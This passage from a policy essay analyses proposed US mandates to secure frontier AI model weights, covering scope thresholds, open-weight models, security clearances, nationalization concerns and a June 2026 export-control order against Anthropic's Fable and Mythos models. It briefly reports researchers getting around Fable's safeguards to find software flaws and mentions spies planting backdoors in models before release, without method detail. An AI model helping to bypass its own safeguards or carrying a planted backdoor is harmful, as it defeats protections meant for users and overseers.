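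The argument for regulating the company rather than the individual model is particularly strong for security. An intruder who gets into a company's network can move from one project to another, and a bribed employee may know about several models. The company also hires the staff, builds the facilities and owns the algorithmic insights. If a duty covered only one model, the company might keep the next model, or the research behind it, on an ordinary server.

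A company-level test would also exclude most of Sacks's long tail of custom models. A hospital that adapts a model for its own records would not become a frontier developer, because it would spend far less than $1 billion on AI research. The test should count spending by affiliates, as the House draft does with revenue, so that a large company could not avoid it by moving its frontier project into a subsidiary that sells nothing.

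The disadvantage of setting requirements by company size is that a large company has many harmless models, and guarding all of them at SL4 would waste money. Legislators could use the company's size to decide who must prepare, and each model's capability to decide how strongly to protect it.

### Unreleased and outdated models

Warner's bill imposes its duties before a provider introduces a model "into interstate or foreign commerce", so a company that never sells its model, like the startup in the example, could use it internally for a year without triggering them. Amodei's plan would cover such models from the start of training because, as *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) explains, thieves can steal an internal model as easily as a released one. Anthropic's June framework also includes internal models in its risk reports if they are substantially riskier than the ones the company sells.

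For security, the start of training is the better trigger. Developers save partly trained copies of a model as they go, and a thief with enough computing power could finish training a stolen copy. Since nobody can test the model's full capability at that stage, the initial level of protection would have to depend on the company's spending, the planned compute and a forecast of the model's capabilities. The regulator could lower the level if the finished model proved harmless.

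The duty to protect a model should also end once better models are free to download. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it is one of the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations. A fixed compute threshold at that level would require OpenAI to protect it indefinitely. The EU's code already exempts models weaker than one that anybody can download. Because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier, many models might need protection against state attackers for about a year.

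The comparison should measure the dangerous capability rather than an average benchmark score, because an old model might be mediocre at most things but still unusually good at designing pathogens. Its weights could also reveal training methods that its developer still uses.

### Cloud hosts and copies abroad

Many developers rent computing power, so their weights are stored in data centers that another company controls. SB 1047 would have regulated operators of large computing clusters as well as developers, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* says Warner's wider legislative package covers the data centers that support frontier models.

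A law that left out hosts would favor the giant in the example, which can build its own secure data center. The startup could only ask its cloud provider for shielding and guards, and the provider might refuse such a small customer. A law could instead require a host to meet the physical part of the standard before it accepts a covered model, which would let the host spread the cost over several developers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest clouds, also develop AI models, so this rule could make startups more dependent on their competitors.

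A developer may also keep copies of a model's weights in other countries to serve customers there. Congress could make an American developer responsible for every copy it creates or authorizes, wherever it is, but could not stop the host government from ordering local staff to open the data center. If the host government is itself likely to steal the weights, the only reliable protection is to keep them out of the country or to store them on chips that can run the model without revealing them.

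Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The United States could require a Chinese company to meet SL4 before it sells its model to Americans, but many of the best Chinese models are already free to download.

### The case for open-weight models

A duty to guard a model's weights has no purpose once the developer has published them. If the duty still applies, it bans publication. A mandate with no provision for open weights would therefore settle whether developers may publish them, one of the most disputed questions in AI policy, perhaps without any legislator voting on it directly.

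Supporters of open weights see them as the best protection against incumbents. A startup that can download a strong model doesn't need billions of dollars for training or permission from OpenAI. It can adapt the model, run it on its own machines and change suppliers. A ban on open weights would force most of these startups to rent models from a few closed developers, the outcome critics of regulatory capture fear most.

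Open-weight models also give customers control. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody can withdraw the copy it already has. CSIS notes that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A foreign company that had built its business on either model lost access.

Researchers need a model's weights for some kinds of safety work. With the weights, they can study the model's internal activity, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. A customer who can only send prompts depends on the access the developer allows. Defenders can use open models to search private code for flaws without showing that code to anyone else.

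The China argument also cuts against a ban. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would not remove powerful open models from the world. It would remove American competition to them, and more of the world's software might come to depend on Chinese models. Parekh notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been on the opposite side from Amodei over open source and China all year. (Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs models, so it gains if they spread widely.)

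A ban could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to model weights, which people cannot read as text.

Supporters say that governments should assess how much risk a published model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and the internet. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them, because it did not think the evidence justified restrictions. Models have become far more capable since then, so that judgment is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

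The argument from extra risk is convincing for a model no more dangerous than those already available. It is much weaker for the first model that can give serious help with a biological weapon, because nobody can recall the model once it is released and users can remove its safeguards. Releasing that model would benefit competition and research, but it would also help every state and terrorist group that downloaded it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customize.

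### Open weights under a mandate

If published models were completely exempt, a company could avoid the cost of guarding a dangerous model by giving it away. Few companies would do this if the model were their main product, but one that earned its money from advertising or chips might.

Legislators could require developers to guard a model's weights until publication, and set a separate rule, based on the model's tested capabilities, for whether developers may publish them. Security before publication would still be useful because a spy could plant a backdoor just before release that would reach everyone who downloaded the model. A spy could also steal any valuable research the developer had not published.

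If a Chinese company published a model as capable as a closed American one, most of the reason to guard the closed model's capabilities would disappear. No American threshold could stop a Chinese company from publishing such a model.

### A scope that limits the advantage to incumbents

The most promising design first selects companies by how much they spend. Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion a year on AI research and development would cover the giant and the startup, and its alternative threshold of $500 million in AI revenue would add the open publisher. The regulator could then set the level of protection for each model according to its capability. Officials could also designate the efficient lab if they found that it had a dangerous model, but they would have to give reasons, allow an appeal, and offer the lab money or space in a secure site.

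At SL4, this design answers most of the charge that the duty would favor incumbents. No company would face the full duty merely for adapting a small model, and those that did face it could usually pay for a security team. Khan warns that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposed framework can act as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to reach the frontier. A company that had to meet every requirement on the day it crossed the threshold might choose to stay just below it. Congress could reduce this remaining burden by phasing in the requirements.

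That cost is still uncertain. The House draft would have the GAO audit the security measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If the audit compared costs at large and small developers, Congress could use better evidence to set the threshold.

Incumbents would keep some advantages. They already have security teams, contribute experts to the draft standards and can reserve scarce secure chips before a startup can. They can also comply more easily with several sets of rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This would let states correct a weak federal standard, but a startup might then have to satisfy different thresholds and inspectors in each state.

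The objection is much stronger at SL5. A $30 billion secure site would equal 15 years of the startup's research budget, so a spending threshold would not help it. Requiring SL5 would leave frontier development to the few companies that could build their own sites, unless the government or a cloud provider rented out space in such sites on equal terms.

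## Clearances, government control and the charge of nationalization

Nationalization usually means that a government takes ownership of a private company or its assets. None of the American bills on protecting model weights would do that. Critics still use the word because a government that helps guard a company against spies has to know who works there, inspect its buildings and perhaps provide those buildings. They argue that a government with these powers would have little need to own the company.

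Part of the disagreement is over what "nationalization" means. The free-market R Street Institute calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization, uses "soft" for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and rejects both. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* uses "soft nationalization" for growing state control over companies that stay in private hands. Government ownership and control do not always go together. The United States holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel but does not run it, and in June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market without owning any of the company.

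Most people who now want public ownership of AI companies have reasons other than protection against espionage. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax paid in stock that would give the public equity in these companies (Fortune, 2026). Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks warned against nationalization while President Trump was considering public stakes. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the companies' models to serve democratic values instead of profits. The security argument is separate, and it could lead to extensive state control even if voters rejected public ownership.

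### From advice to a state project

The main security proposals differ in how much power they would give the government over a developer.

| Step | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Influence only | Section 6601 of the 2026 defense act |
| Shared intelligence | Regular contact with the company's security staff | The June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11 |
| Cleared staff | A say in who does sensitive work | Aschenbrenner's list of measures |
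| Inspectors on site | A continuous view of the company's work | Gekker and colleagues; the SAFE AI Act draft |
| Government-owned sites run by companies | Control of the building | Nevo's full-scale SL5 sites |
| A single state project | Control of the research, staff and models | Harris and Harris's project |

A company can ignore advice or stop attending intelligence briefings, but it can't easily leave a government site if it has nowhere else to train its models. Even the last step, a national project, need not involve a seizure, since Aschenbrenner thought it might formally be a joint venture between the government, cloud providers and AI companies.

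The power to block a model's release does not fit neatly on this scale, because a government can use it without helping the company with security. The Cairo Review expects US government control to grow in stages, from reporting and testing, to conditions on training and release, to classified work in secure facilities. It considers a takeover a serious option only if those stages fail or there is a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a major training run that officials learn about too late.

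A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up oversight options for Congress to consider, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seemed likely. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would also have to provide their model weights on request or pay at least $1 million a day.

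### What clearances would add

A security clearance has a narrower purpose than an employer's background check. RAND distinguishes it from a decision about whether someone is suitable for a government job, because a clearance focuses on protecting national security information. A developer's weights are normally private property, not classified information, so the usual clearance process does not apply to the people who guard them. Before it could clear those people, the government would have to classify something about the model, give the company classified work or obtain new legal authority.

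A company that wants its staff cleared needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it. Officials also examine whether foreign owners or investors could influence the company. Several frontier developers have taken money from Gulf state funds, which could complicate that review. Investigators then check each employee's finances, foreign contacts, past conduct and other records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of these investigations, took about eight months on average to process a Top Secret clearance in late 2024.

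Getting a Top Secret clearance takes longer than the six months in which the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5. If the people who guard the weights needed these clearances, a company would have to start the process before it decided to raise its security. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes a similar problem inside government, which typically takes months to hire people although "days matter" in a crisis. Nevo proposes faster clearances for key industry staff so that agencies can share classified intelligence with them.

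Without cleared staff, a company cannot learn the classified details of a threat or read the full results of a classified attack exercise. It may also lack some government equipment. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether commercially certified encryption is strong enough or developers need the "Type 1" devices that the NSA approves for classified information.

Clearing a few people would solve only part of this problem. A cleared security chief might learn that spies had compromised a supplier but be unable to tell uncleared engineers why they had to replace its equipment. The engineers might then misjudge how urgent the work was or miss the same weakness elsewhere.

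Developers could use the SL5 Task Force's private vetting, which is modeled on the clearance system, without the government. But the task force's *Personnel Screening*, part of its June 2026 revision, describes a formal partnership with government investigators as the option that "provides the strongest assurance". Even the private version would benefit greatly from information that only the government has.

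The government also has legal powers that an employer lacks. Lying on a federal clearance form is a crime, but an applicant who lies on a company's copy of that form usually loses only the job. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. In California, the subject of certain outside background reports has the right to request a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

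Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about an employee's access. This would avoid showing a suspected spy the evidence, but an innocent employee might never learn what the suspicion was. Contractors' employees who are denied a clearance can usually appeal, but an AI researcher who lost access because of an informal recommendation might not be able to unless Congress created that right.

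### What would happen to foreign staff

Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. Another count, covering researchers worldwide, found that 38 percent of those who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

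Neither figure measures how many people a clearance rule would exclude. Many foreign-born researchers have become American citizens, and some who studied abroad have been American citizens from birth. The companies do not publish the citizenship of their staff.

Clearances and export controls would also affect different people. Only American citizens can hold a clearance, apart from rare grants of limited access to specific information. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but they generally exempt permanent residents. If 1,000 people at a developer worked with model weights, including 150 permanent residents and 250 other foreign nationals, export controls could restrict the 250, while a clearance requirement would exclude all 400.

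Requiring clearances for fewer jobs would reduce the damage. If only the 30 people able to copy the raw weights needed clearances, a large developer could probably fill those positions with citizens. If everyone who used an unreleased model needed a clearance, the company might lose a large part of its research staff.

Defense contractors and chip companies already employ foreigners under technology control plans, which specify who may see controlled material and how the company monitors them. Just Security proposes that AI developers do the same, with light checks for most staff and much stricter ones for people who can move weights or disable safeguards. Developers would also have to log employees' prompts and the model's outputs, because an internal model can produce controlled information that was never in a stored file.

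The license exceptions that let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries do not cover Chinese nationals, so a company may need a separate license for each Chinese employee and must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The policy is to deny such licenses for weapons-related technical data. Some Chinese researchers would therefore have to stay out of certain biological or chemical tests, though not necessarily out of all work with the model.

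Before the June executive order, officials discussed a much broader ban that would have barred foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, but the industry objected, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. Such a ban would close one route for foreign recruiters. It would also send some of the best researchers to competitors, and China is the main alternative destination.

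Citizenship is a poor substitute for investigating individuals. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen were American citizens with high clearances when they spied for Moscow, and both went undetected for years. Employers have good reason to examine an employee's circumstances because a foreign government can threaten relatives abroad, but some citizens have such relatives too. American law also generally forbids employers to reject refugees and many permanent residents over their citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it, so a company acting alone may not be free to hire only citizens.

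### Power, secrecy and a single project

Critics worry most that officials could use powers acquired for security for other purposes. The James Madison Institute argues that if the White House must approve models before release, it can extract concessions from companies whose revenue depends on that approval. A security inspector would have similar leverage. Officials might cite a vulnerability in a company's data center to stop the company when their real objection is to its politics or its refusal to remove a safeguard.

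The government has already used clearances in this way. In April 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum revoking the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The memorandum also suspended clearances held by people at organizations connected to Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. A developer that needed clearances for everyone guarding its model weights would be much more exposed to such an order.

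A company that depended on a government-owned site would be even more exposed to government pressure. Anthropic could resist the Pentagon over the military use of its models because it could manage without the contract. It would have found it much harder to refuse if its newest model had been in a building the Defense Department owned.

Secrecy makes abuses harder to discover. Some of what the public knows about poor security at AI developers came from employees, including the former OpenAI researchers who spoke to Gladstone AI. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks to officials. If the government classified the research, an employee who took a complaint about security to a journalist could go to prison. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees could still hear the complaint in private, but outside experts couldn't check whether they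 handled it properly.

This objection is weaker for weights than for algorithmic insights. A developer can secure its weights and still publish the results of its safety evaluations or let outsiders test the model. But protecting its methods might mean withholding research that others need to judge those results.

Merging the leading companies into one project would concentrate power the most. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered whether the West should have only one project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). They found the question very uncertain but leaned against a single project, mainly because of the power it would give whoever controlled it. With several companies, a researcher who objects to one can join another, and officials can compare what each says about the risks.

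Merging the companies would leave fewer places to guard, but it would not by itself make theft less likely. Suppose four companies each face one serious attempt with a 20 percent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59 percent. If the government merges the companies and spies make all four attempts on the merged project, each with the same chance of success, the overall chance is still about 59 percent.

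If better protection cut each attempt's chance of success to 10 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall to about 34 percent, and the same would be true at four separate companies. A single project needs only one set of secure buildings, specialized chips and experienced guards, all of which are scarce, but one successful theft could take everything.

### Nuclear plants and defense firms

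Supporters of strict security reply that the United States already requires it of some privately owned companies. Private companies own most of the country's nuclear plants, which have armed guards and on-site federal inspectors and undergo mock attacks. Defense firms such as Lockheed Martin still have shareholders and competitors, even though many of their staff hold clearances and the government inspects how they protect classified information.

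The rules for nuclear plants are a precedent for a duty like SL3, but not for requiring a private company to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Federal rules expressly say that a plant need not have protections designed for attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The owner must be able to stop terrorists and saboteurs, and the government is responsible for defending against other states. The government protects nuclear weapons against other states at sites that it owns and contractors run, which is the arrangement Nevo proposes for SL5.

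Defense firms are a closer comparison because they must protect secrets from foreign spies. They have not always succeeded, as the theft of F-35 designs showed. The government is their main customer and generally pays for their security through the price of its contracts. A frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users, by contrast, would have to pay for most of its own protection unless the government subsidized it.

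The defense industry also illustrates the critics' fear of concentration. By the Pentagon's count, the number of leading aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five. Much of that decline came from mergers after the Cold War, when military budgets shrank, so it is weak evidence that security rules cause concentration. Still, the Pentagon cannot easily replace one of only five major suppliers, and because it is their main buyer, they cannot easily defy it.

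The Cairo Review expects frontier developers to become more like defense firms, with private owners, cleared staff, mandatory reporting and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. Supporters can cite this as proof that strict security does not require nationalization, though critics would call it nationalization in all but name. The comparison shows that a company can keep its owners and profits under strict security, but it gives little reassurance that the company would stay independent.

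A mandate might also make a takeover less likely. If a government discovered that China had stolen a very dangerous model, it might rush to take over the remaining developers, but it would have less reason to if it trusted their security. This is plausible but speculative, and a government could equally use a failed inspection as an excuse for a takeover. In either case, officials would have reason to hesitate, because they can take over a company's computers but can't force its best researchers to stay.

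### The export-control order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which set up voluntary testing of frontier models, disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department stopped a release by other means.

Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organizations defending computer systems. On June 12 the department told the company that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to either version, even inside the United States. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported that night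 in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics about the national security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and a new filter blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, though it says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

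The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back in service the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* interpreted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's conditions as concessions Anthropic made in exchange for the reversal. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, so not all of it was a concession.

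The legal basis was doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit, partly because the Commerce Department itself had said that potential access to information that does not yet exist does not count as a release. The rescinded diffusion rule would have given model weights a clearer category. Anthropic complied and negotiated because even a successful lawsuit could have left its newest models unavailable for longer.

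Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, and in July it received approval for a broad release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the White House then finished its framework for frontier models without publishing it. This made it hard for companies' lawyers to advise them on the rules.

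Critics with quite different politics reached similar conclusions. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary program had become involuntary preapproval, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime. The Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate but warns that a president could secretly favor one party or company when deciding who gets a new model first.

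The episode is strong evidence that the government can exert control over an AI developer without a security mandate. No federal law required Anthropic to protect its weights to any particular standard, yet officials shut down its two newest models within hours.

The Fable order is much weaker evidence about whether to require SL4 or SL5. The published concern was that users could get around Fable's safeguards through ordinary access, not that spies could steal the weights, so a developer with perfectly protected weights could have received the same order.

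The episode does show the danger of a badly written mandate. If Congress let officials use secret evidence to suspend a developer for weak security, it would give them a firmer legal basis for what they did in June. Officials could also misuse security findings more easily than findings about a model's behavior. Outsiders could test Anthropic's claim that weaker models found the same flaws, but they could not check a classified report about a spy in its data center.

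A mandate could limit this power by requiring written reasons, a short time limit on emergency orders and prompt review by a judge with access to the classified evidence. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is a precedent. The president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its American wind farms on security grounds, and a federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

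These safeguards would do little if officials could avoid them by returning to export controls. A mandate meant to restrain the government as well as developers would therefore have to apply the same limits to any order withdrawing an American model on security grounds, whichever law officials use.
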